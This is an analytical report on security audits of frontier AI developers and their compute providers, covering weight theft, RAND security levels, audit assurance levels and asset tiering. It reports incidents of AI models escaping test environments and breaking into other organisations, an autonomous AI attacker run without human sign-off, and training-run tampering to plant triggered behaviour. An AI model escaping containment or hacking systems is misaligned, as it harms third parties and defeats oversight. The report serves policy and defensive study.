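# Security audits of frontier AI companies and their compute providers

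## AI companies, their data centres and the attackers they face

A security audit of an AI company is an outside assessor's check of how well the company protects its assets against theft and sabotage. The assessor sees evidence that the public does not and measures the company against a stated standard. The AI companies in this report are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of their work runs on hardware that other companies own. The developers' compute providers are the suppliers of that hardware, from chips and servers to cloud services and buildings. An audit that covered only the developer's own premises would miss many of the machines that hold its models.

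### What there is to steal or sabotage

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. During training, a program repeatedly shows the model a piece of text, measures how far off its predictions are and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next predictions. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which supplied much of the field's vocabulary, the research organisation RAND called the weights a company's "crown jewels", largely because of what they cost to produce. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). A thief avoids the training cost and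 pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but can sometimes infer it from the weights. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's filters or monitoring, and nobody can recall it. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. Frontier weights fill terabytes of storage, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice than a stolen password or memo.

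Weights also exist before training ends. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of them fail, so engineers periodically save the model's state and restart from the last save. Each save, or checkpoint, contains a full set of weights, and a late one may be worth nearly as much as the finished model. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data among the routes an attacker can take, and forgotten checkpoints are an obvious source of such copies.

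*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to training methods, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. It reports that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method is useful only once it has been applied in training. That takes chips, data and engineers, but a rival that has them can use the method in every model it trains afterwards. Methods are also much harder to protect than weights, because some of the best are short. Experts at the authors' workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call.

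Some attackers want to change a model rather than copy it. Anyone who controls a training run's data, code and saved weights can degrade the model or plant behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen signal. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper on AI as infrastructure, warns that such tampering may go unnoticed as long as the model's outputs look correct. It also describes an attack later in the supply chain, in July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from running.

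A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions through the ordinary customer interface and trains its own model on the answers. Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent this, because the attacker has access as a customer. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale.

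### One model's path to its users

When a developer trains a new model, its researchers write the code and prepare the data on the company's own laptops and office network. Weights sometimes end up there too. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions copies on researchers' hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected companies to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

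The training run happens in a data centre built for the purpose. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes these training sites from inference sites, which run finished models for users and can be closer to cities. Training sites need enormous power and are increasingly in remote places, such as parts of Iowa and Wyoming. Several companies may be involved in one site. A landlord owns the building and supplies electricity and cooling, and a cloud company installs servers and rents them to the developer. A server maker assembles the servers using chips that one firm designed and another manufactured, often in East Asia. Sometimes a single company fills several of these roles, as Google does with its own chips and data centres.

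Once training ends, the weights begin to travel. RAND distinguishes five settings that need protection:

- the training run itself;
- the research environment, where staff adjust and study the trained model;
- internal deployment, where the developer's own employees use it;
- the public interface, through which customers send requests over the internet;
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines.

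Using a model's weights in a new setting can require new copies and new software, and can give more people some kind of access. Once customers are using the model, its weights may be stored in several data centres maintained by technicians who have never worked for the developer. The developer and the cloud company divide security duties by contract, and neither necessarily knows all the security arrangements.

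Suppliers far from the model matter for the same reason. Lee recounts that in 2024 criminals used ransomware against Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centres, and reached its accounts and banking data. Some attacks are physical. ARI reports that Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Missiles and ransomware can stop a training run or take a service offline, though they do not steal weights.

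### The attackers

How much security an AI company or data centre needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. The table summarises the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce in full.

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
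|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skills, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several trades, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
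| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the lowest category to the highest. A state can also tap communications networks, give its hackers legal cover and place its own candidates in a company's hiring process. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

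Little is known about what attackers in the top classes, OC4 and OC5, can do. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed far less about them than about OC1 to OC3. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone judging the danger from published incidents alone would underestimate it.

Insiders are in OC3 alongside crime syndicates because RAND judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment. A disgruntled researcher has a far smaller budget than a syndicate but already holds a badge and a password. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. A recent case is consistent with that concern, though no court has yet tested it. On 13 October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive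 conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. He had been in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. A recorder in a meeting room can capture discussion of methods and plans, but it can't copy model weights.

AI has begun to make it harder to sort attackers into RAND's five classes. In 2026 the security firm Symantec set up a decoy server and captured the full instructions for an automated attacker that runs on other people's AI models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes how the operators told it to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, finding targets, breaking in and stealing databases and credentials. None of the individual techniques was new, but the researchers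 thought that the combination lowered the skill such a campaign requires. RAND's definitions still apply, because they describe the effort to which an operation is comparable, but more people can now mount an operation of a given class. In a July case reported in O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), OpenAI said that its own AI systems had escaped a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. None of the five classes was written for an attacker that works for no one and starts out inside the developer's own systems.

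### Five levels of security

For each class of attacker RAND defined a security level (SL), named after the strongest opposition it should withstand.

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional hackers who attack opportunistically or with moderate effort.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations.
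- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The weaker wording for SL5 is deliberate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which begins to turn that level into a detailed standard, keeps a similar hedge. RAND listed sample controls, meaning specific safeguards, for every level but said that the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The original scale also covers only the theft of weights, so a company could reach SL4 and still be open to sabotage. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a company could also reasonably hold its weights at SL4 and its training methods at SL2. An assessor told that a company is at SL3 would therefore want to ask which assets that covers.

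The best public indication of frontier AI companies' security levels is a December 2026 Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from the same year, also places frontier companies at roughly SL3. If both are right, these companies can probably stop a criminal gang but should not expect to stop a determined state.

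### Why outsiders want to check, and the reply

The best available figure comes from anonymous sources. Customers, governments and neighbours cannot inspect a developer's network, and the companies' own statements do not help much. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier blog post, collected several of these statements. Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, xAI said it could stop a motivated non-state thief, and OpenAI did not say which attackers it could stop. The post describes DeepMind's claim as credible and xAI's as very implausible, and includes a guess that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, but none of the three had published enough evidence to settle how secure it was. Companies are right to withhold some details, because a full account of their defences would help attackers, but an assessor bound to confidentiality can inspect what the public cannot.

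AI companies' security warrants outside scrutiny because a breach can harm people outside the company. Secrecy alone would not justify it, since most firms keep their security private and few people mind. If criminals steal a model that can find software flaws or help design a pathogen, the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead, but much of the remaining damage falls on people who had no say in how well the model was guarded. RAND noted that when companies each write their own threat model, one security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far beyond its employer.

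Competition may also discourage spending on security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that developers may see security as a cost that slows them down, and may hold back on it if they believe their rivals are not spending either. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, in part because less careful competitors would rush ahead. The Indian Express reports that, according to five people familiar with OpenAI, staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and states. One of the sources said that the company had moved a quarter of its production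 engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Both accounts could be true, and readers cannot tell how far the new effort has fixed the earlier weaknesses without access to the company's systems.

Opponents of government intervention can reasonably argue that AI developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights and methods, which are their most valuable property, and the money and technical skill to do it. Several have also published commitments to strengthen security as their models improve. Mitch and colleagues set out this case before answering it, and add that strict requirements could shut out small firms, slow large ones and give an advantage to foreign competitors under looser rules. There is also little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing great harm to society, whereas there is for nuclear power and the electricity grid.

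The commercial argument is strongest for the lower levels. Any company that sells access to a model wants to keep out ordinary criminals and rivals, and the measures needed are mostly good industry practice. The argument is weaker towards SL5, where the precautions slow research and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. How much that matters depends on how dangerous the models become, and Mitch and colleagues think the policy choice depends on this too. Their warnings about burden, though, apply mainly to compulsory security standards. An audit that only establishes what level a company has reached takes money and staff time, but does not by itself oblige anyone to build an SL5 data centre.

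## What a security audit is and what other checks can show

Suppose a frontier developer announces that only ten people can read the weights of its best model. Such a limit is one of the simplest protections against insiders, but the developer could give that number in good faith and be wrong by a wide margin, depending on what it means by "read" and "the weights". "Read" might cover only the staff whose accounts have permission to copy the file, or also the administrators who can grant themselves that permission and the technicians at the cloud company who can open the server. "The weights" might mean only the finished model in its main store, or also checkpoints, backups and the copies that serve customers.

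In a security audit, an outside assessor uses non-public evidence to judge a company's security against a stated standard. Most other checks lack at least one of these elements, and some assess something other than the company's security.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of AI companies in detail. These audits cover safety as well as security and combine verification with evaluation, both of which require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation, in an audit, means measuring the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, which a company can fail to meet even if its claims are true. In the example, auditors would verify whether the true number is ten, and evaluate whether ten is few enough and what would stop one of the ten from leaving with a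 copy.

An auditor would start by finding every place that holds a copy of the weights, including those at compute providers. The auditor would then take the access lists from the storage systems themselves, since a policy document shows only what the company intended. The auditor would compare the lists with staff records, check the logs for anyone else who had opened the files, and ask an employee who supposedly lacks access to try to open them. The audit might find that on a certain date, in the systems examined, fourteen people and three automated programs could copy the weights, which would be a narrower but much more useful statement than the company's own.

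### The company's own word

In self-attestation, a company signs a statement that it meets a standard. A signature under the ten-person claim would show that somebody was willing to vouch for it. If a false statement carries a penalty, the signer also has a reason to check the claim first. But nobody outside the company would have counted the people with access.

Two older American cases suggest how far to trust organisations that vouch for themselves. US law requires health-care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them to protect electronic health records and analyse the risks to them, but no official certifies these organisations in advance. The Office for Civil Rights in the US health department audited 166 providers and insurers and 41 contractors, and published the results in its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). Among those it examined on risk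 analysis, only 14% of the providers and insurers and 17% of the contractors substantially met their duty. On risk management, 94% of the providers and insurers and 88% of the contractors fell short.

These were desk audits, in which the auditors judged only the documents that organisations sent in. The figures show that a clear legal duty without regular inspection was not enough to get most of the audited organisations to produce an adequate account of their own risks. They do not show how many hospitals could have kept out a thief, because some may have had decent protection but poor records of it.

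The second case is closer to strict self-attestation. Defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information agree in their contracts to follow a government standard with 110 security requirements. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general published *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems*, which examined a small, non-random sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Some did not enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and some had not fixed known vulnerabilities. The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking a contractor's network before awarding the contract.

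A sample of that kind cannot give a failure rate for the whole defence industry. The faults are still informative because they were so ordinary. Any competent assessor can check for a missing second login step in an afternoon. Frontier developers have more money, better engineers and more to lose than a typical clinic or parts supplier, so they are likely to have fewer basic faults, but an assessor would still need to check.

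### Internal audit

Many companies have internal teams that check other departments' work. These teams may well produce the most accurate number for the ten-person claim, because they can query any system and know which old projects left copies behind. But outsiders must rely on the company's account of what the team found and how thoroughly it looked. Brundage and colleagues consider such teams not independent enough to give credible assurance on their own, even when they have some freedom from the departments they inspect.

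On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three other organisations. Its own staff found this by reviewing records of past tests, which they began doing after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic had run 141,006 such tests and that the break-ins went back as far as April. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told them that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them".

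The company's staff were able to find the problem, and the company published it. But they searched only after bad news from a rival, when the break-ins had already gone unnoticed for months. An outside auditor might have missed them too, but a standard requiring regular proof that test environments were sealed would at least have made the search routine.

The other episode shows that outsiders can learn little from an internal result. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security. According to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report, the company's internal checks had found more than 18,000 security problems that needed attention. That number could mean that security was weak or that the search was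 unusually thorough. Outsiders can't tell which without the list and some measure of how serious each problem is.

### Certificates

Many technology companies hold a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For both, an outside assessor checks private evidence against a written standard, so they are audits in the broad sense, but they are limited by what they cover.

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm uses general criteria from the American accountants' professional body to examine the controls a company has described. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. To earn the certificate, a company must show that it identifies its risks, chooses controls for them and reviews the results. In both kinds of assessment, the company has a large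 say in which parts of its business the assessor examines.

A Type 2 report could show that managers approve each request for access and that staff lose their access when they leave. The accountants would also test the ten-person limit if the company had listed it among its controls. Otherwise, the company could have a clean report no matter how many people had access. Neither scheme sets a maximum number of people with access, and neither is designed around an attacker with the resources of a state.

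### Scans and staged attacks

An automated scan is a program that searches computers for known faults, such as missing updates or storage left open to the internet. A nightly scan of the right cloud account could list every user with permission to open the weights, so an eleventh user would appear on the list within a day. The scan would not show that six people share one of the ten accounts, and it would miss any copy of the weights in a system it was not set up to search.

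In a penetration test, skilled people attack the company with its permission. Brundage and colleagues value the method because testers look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses, which following a checklist doesn't involve. If the testers obtain the weights through the account of someone outside the ten people said to have access, they have refuted the claim. If they fail, they have shown only that this team did not find a way in during the weeks it had and under the agreed rules, whereas real attackers can take longer and don't have to follow those rules.

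*AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that friendly hackers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service where its staff do much of their work, by exploiting flaws in other companies' software. Access to Slack falls far short of access to model weights, but an inspection confined to Anthropic's own systems could easily have missed that route. Audits can include both scans and staged attacks, and auditors then use the results, along with records, interviews and inspection, to reach a conclusion.

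### Tests of what a model can do

In a capability test, evaluators give a model tasks, such as writing a program that exploits a software flaw, and record how well it does. The results don't show who can read the model's weights, but they do show how much that access matters, because a model that can break into networks is more valuable to a thief, and more harmful in a thief's hands, than one that can't.

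People confuse security audits with other checks partly because the same organisations may do both. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessors of frontier AI had only the access of ordinary users and concentrated on the models, with little attention to how the companies were run. Arrangements that give assessors more access are beginning to appear. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no standards for such work existed yet. Evaluators inside a company have the access that an audit needs, but until they have a standard to apply, their findings are closer to an expert opinion than to an audit.

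### Four levels of assurance

Some true audits deserve more trust than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence a reader can place in an auditor's conclusions. The levels rate the audit rather than the company, so a thorough audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's security is poor. The levels differ mainly in how much auditors see, how long they stay and how much they have to take on trust.

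| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What a dishonest company could still hide | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its interface; an organisation chart; written statements; a few internal documents | Almost anything, because auditors take its statements largely at face value | $300,000 to $600,000 |
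| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Systems outside the sample; secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Only very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
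| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, across all infrastructure; sites and staff at short notice | Evasion methods that even well-funded designers of the checks had not foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor checking the ten-person claim would read the access policy and question whoever is responsible for it. The auditor could discover that the policy lists thirty names, but not that everyone ignores it. At AAL-2, the auditor would sample the real logs and ask engineers in several teams how they get the weights when they need them. This would probably reveal sloppy practices, but it might miss a second store of the weights that the company never mentioned.

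An AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to look anywhere and would watch the access lists as they changed, so the auditor should quickly notice a new copy or a new name. This still assumes that the monitoring works, that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent, and that the company is not trying to cheat on a large scale. AAL-4 drops the last assumption. Several independent teams would make unannounced visits, take sample hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power or theft. The proposal borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties because audits this strong may one day have to support agreements between the United States and China.

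The two upper levels are still largely plans. The January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to become so by the middle of the year. It estimated that, with prompt investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain. It counted a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a research organisation, among the first AAL-1 audits. That review dealt with sabotage by the company's own AI models rather than theft of the weights.

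### What the auditors look at

A long audit with deep access can still mislead if it examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor judges one part of the company correctly but readers take the verdict to cover the whole company. They describe four forms of this error, any of which could undermine the ten-person claim.

The auditor might examine only the best-known model, while an equally capable research version is stored on a server that hundreds of people use. The access settings might change a week after the visit. Two components that are safe separately might be unsafe together, for example when only ten people can access the model weights directly, but so can a program that any engineer can edit. The auditor might also inspect the well-defended interface through which customers send requests, when the weak point is the training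 system behind it. This last case matters in practice because at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

The paper therefore recommends that auditors consider the whole company: its models and software, its computing hardware, and the people and rules that govern both. It includes hardware partly because gaps in a company's records of its computing use may point to activity that the auditors do not know about. An audit can still focus on one topic, but its report should state what the auditor left out and what a reader must assume to extend the result to the rest of the company.

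### The recommendation, and objections to it

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. One definition they suggest for this second group is companies that, within the past year, have produced a system less than three months behind the best one at the time.

AAL-1, the baseline, looks weak for checking security claims. Most of its methods involve questioning a model and reading documents about it, which helps to find dangerous abilities but reveals little about who can copy a file. An AAL-1 audit of the ten-person claim would be only a small improvement on self-attestation. The paper acknowledges that engagements this light would not count as audits under some other fields' rules, and defends them as better than self-assessment alone. That is a fair way to start, but the paper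 lists basic failures of security controls among the things that AAL-2 can detect, and not for AAL-1. A customer or government worried about theft should therefore treat AAL-2 as the minimum.

Cost is the most obvious objection. The available estimates come "with very high uncertainty" and cover safety as well as security. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would add a little over 1% to the $78 million that RAND reported for training GPT-4, which a leading developer can easily afford. A small company just behind the leaders would find it harder to afford. The scarcer resource may be the time of security engineers, who can't repair faults while they are answering an auditor's questions. Any savings from automation may also disappear if auditors use the new tools to investigate more thoroughly.

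Secrecy is a more serious concern, because an audit makes new copies of sensitive knowledge. An intruder could steal an auditor's laptop and use the notes on it to find the company's weak points. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices it issues, and that sensitive topics be divided among people who each see only a part. Companies negotiating a merger already use similar "clean rooms" and "clean teams". Another option is for the auditor to run tests inside a sealed part of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

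Unlike someone who studies a model's inner workings, a security auditor doesn't need to hold the weights. The auditor can check who is able to read them by examining access lists and logs and inspecting the machines. The lists and logs are sensitive too, but they can stay on the premises. The risk of leaks grows with the assurance level, because AAL-4 relies on several teams with full access, and each additional person could leak information. A company worried about spies therefore has better grounds to resist AAL-4 than AAL-2.

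The third objection is that audits turn into box-ticking. The paper raises the same concern, noting that financial auditing has long suffered from attention to procedure at the expense of larger problems, and that Enron and Wirecard had professional auditors during their accounting scandals. The same could happen with the ten-person claim. A company could cut its access list to ten people, then let a program controlled by one of them fetch the weights for anyone who asks. An auditor following a checklist would count ten names and accept the claim.

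To prevent this, the paper recommends that auditors choose their own methods, widen the inquiry when something looks odd, and attack the systems as well as read about them. This freedom makes results harder to compare, since two auditors may test different things. The paper also calls for common criteria, but acknowledges that no sufficiently detailed and generally accepted set existed when it was written. Some tension between common criteria and auditors' freedom will remain however good the criteria become. For security, it seems right to lean towards the auditor's judgement, because attackers are not limited to what a checklist covers.

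### A rating without access

Outside groups can rate a company without its cooperation. They grade it using published policies, news of incidents and whatever current or former staff will tell them. In July 2025, Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) covered two such ratings by non-profit groups. Anthropic came first in both, with a C+ in one and 35 out of 100 in the other. Both groups rated how companies handled catastrophic risks in general, rather than their defences against theft. Rankings can change quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

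An outside rater could record a company's claim that only ten people have access to its model weights, and could lower the company's rating if a former employee remembered being the twentieth person to use them. But the rater could not count the people who have access today.

This limitation matters for the unconfirmed Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which unnamed sources said that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments and replied that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

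If that is right, the assessments were not audits in the sense used by Brundage and colleagues, however expert the assessors were. They could still be correct. Without access, an assessor can show that a company falls short of a security level far more easily than that it has reached one. A single missing safeguard is enough to show that a company falls short, and outsiders can sometimes learn of one from an incident, a former employee or the company itself. To show that a company has reached a level, an assessor has to know that many safeguards exist and work, including those that the company never discusses in public.

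Some claims in the Financial Times finding are therefore better supported than others. The claim that neither company could reliably stop a capable state is fairly well supported. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, made it under her own name. Faisal also reports that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described sophisticated insiders and some state attacks as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The claim that the companies have roughly reached SL3 is weaker, because an assessor who had not seen the internal systems could easily have missed a serious vulnerability or a good defence that the company does not disclose.

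Other evidence does little to establish the exact level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate, but the two outside judgements may both draw on the same public incidents. In its reply, as reported, Anthropic disputes the method but does not give a different level. The reply also does not make clear whether RAND had private information from another source, such as staff interviews.

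Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. On the known facts, that rule does not apply here, because the reports don't indicate that RAND asked for access and Anthropic refused. Anthropic could still answer the criticism by admitting an assessor. On the day the Financial Times report appeared, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems to assess models and safety measures, according to Daily Sabah. If that access included the systems that store the weights, an assessor could replace the phrase "at or just below" with a list of the safeguards that work and those that don't.

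## Which assets are critical and how to sort them into tiers

An auditor with several months at a frontier developer cannot examine every server, account and laptop with equal care. Large security programmes usually set priorities by sorting assets into tiers. A tier is a class of assets or companies that get the same protection and scrutiny. Sorting mistakes are hard to correct later. If a company puts an old checkpoint in the bottom tier, even a competent auditor may never look at it.

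### What makes an asset critical

An asset's criticality is the harm that would follow if an attacker stole, altered or disabled it. It is easy to confuse with the likelihood of an attack or the asset's market value.

How often criminals attack an asset and how much it would sell for are poor guides to how critical it is. Criminals often attack payroll systems, but a stolen payroll file mostly hurts the people listed in it. The code of a popular app may be very valuable to a competitor, but its theft would mainly hurt shareholders. Some assets with no market value are highly critical. ARI relays Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws. A responsible developer would never sell a list of unrepaired flaws, but a thief could use it to break into hospitals and utilities until the flaws were fixed.

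The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Mission Assurance Construct Implementation* (2023), which governs how the US military assesses the assets its missions depend on, separates criticality from threat and vulnerability. Assessors score each from 0.01 to 1 and combine the scores only when they calculate risk.

AI companies have good reason to copy this separation. If the likelihood of attack counted towards the tier, an asset that nobody was known to have attacked would drop to a lower tier, even though RAND's experts thought that most top-level state attacks never become public. If vulnerability counted, a well-defended asset would also drop, and might lose the scrutiny that kept it well defended. Likelihood still matters for spending, because a company that can afford to better protect only one of two equally critical assets should consider which one attackers are more likely to target.

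The harm also depends on what the attacker does with the asset. In the US system for classified information, as Mitch and colleagues describe it, the labels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret reflect the damage a leak could do. The military's system for bases and equipment is mostly about losing the use of them. These two concerns can conflict, since a second copy of a model's weights makes losing the first much less serious but gives a thief another place to steal them from. A developer should therefore consider theft, tampering and loss separately and base the tier on the worst of the three, much as US federal rules for cloud services do.

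### Companies, sites or single assets

Tiers can apply to whole companies, to sites or to single assets. The choice affects what an audit is likely to miss.

Mitch and colleagues outline a mandatory scheme for companies that develop general-purpose models above a threshold of training compute (the total amount of calculation used in training). Each developer would register its model and assess itself, and the scheme would then assign it a tier according to risk. Training compute is an attractive entry test because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins.

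A training compute threshold is also a poor measure of harm. A company that rents out servers for others to train on may train nothing itself, and a firm that runs another developer's weights on its own machines may also fall below the threshold. The threshold also goes out of date. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving about every eight months, a developer could match today's models in two years with about an eighth as much. A fixed threshold would then miss new models as capable as those it once covered. ARI proposes classifying AI systems by how close they are to the frontier, what they are for, which sector uses them and how they could affect health, safety and security. This comes closer to measuring criticality, but it requires testing and judgement, and companies can dispute the classification.

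Fences, guards and power supplies are best assessed by site, because everything in a building shares them. Sorting other assets by site is harder, because model weights move between sites, an administrator can control a data centre from another continent, and one building may hold both a developer's most dangerous model and another tenant's low-sensitivity data.

A list of individual assets can record each copy of the weights and each system that handles them. This approach is the most precise and takes the most work. The list goes out of date when an engineer makes a new copy, and it can make a system look harmless when the danger comes from its connections to other systems.

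These units work best together. A company's tier can determine whether it needs an audit, a site's tier can determine its level of physical protection, and the tiers of individual assets can determine where the auditor spends time.

### Chemical plants and the electricity grid

The US Department of Homeland Security sorted high-risk chemical plants into four tiers, with Tier 1 the highest, under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) until the programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023. A plant that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to fill in an online survey, which the department used to decide whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, which tier it belonged in. Most plants that filled in the survey received no tier and had no further security duties under the programme.

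Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the US Department of Homeland Security distinguished chemicals that could poison the neighbourhood if released from those that a thief could turn into a weapon elsewhere. Model weights resemble the second group, since the harm happens wherever the thief takes them. Unlike chemicals, however, weights can be copied, so stealing them doesn't reduce what the developer holds. CFATS assigned plants to tiers by risk, which included threat and vulnerability as well as criticality.

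The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the electricity industry, has three impact ratings for computer systems, based on the equipment they could disrupt. Systems at the largest control centres are high-impact. Those at a power plant of 1,500 megawatts or more can be medium-impact, and other systems that matter to the grid are low-impact. The test is whether losing or misusing a system would harm the grid within 15 minutes, and utilities must ignore any backups when they apply it. Any other device on a protected network takes the rating of the highest-rated system on that network.

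An AI developer could borrow the last two rules. Backups do not prevent theft, so a developer should not let them lower the tier of its weights. The network rule makes sense because intruders often break into a less valuable machine and move from there to a more valuable one. The 15-minute limit would not suit AI developers well, because a tampered model might behave normally for months before it did any harm.

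### The US military's programme

The military's mission assurance programme is the most useful of these models because it links an asset's tier to a schedule and to named duties. The Department of Defense's *Mission Assurance Construct* (2018), revised in 2022, sets out these links in full. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI10-2400* (2026) shows that the programme's tiers were still in use in March 2026.

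Suppose a military command has to supply aircraft in its region during a war, and all their fuel arrives at one pier. The command is the mission owner, because it needs the pier to do its job. The navy runs the pier and pays for it, so it is the asset owner.

1. The command breaks its mission into tasks and states what each requires, such as a certain number of tons of fuel a day.
2. The navy works out which of its assets those tasks depend on, and nominates the pier.
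3. The head of the command checks the nomination and confirms the tier. The pier is in Tier 1 if the mission would fail without it, and in Tier 2 if the mission would be seriously weakened.
4. The command records what losing the pier would do to the mission, and what would have to change for the pier to leave the list.

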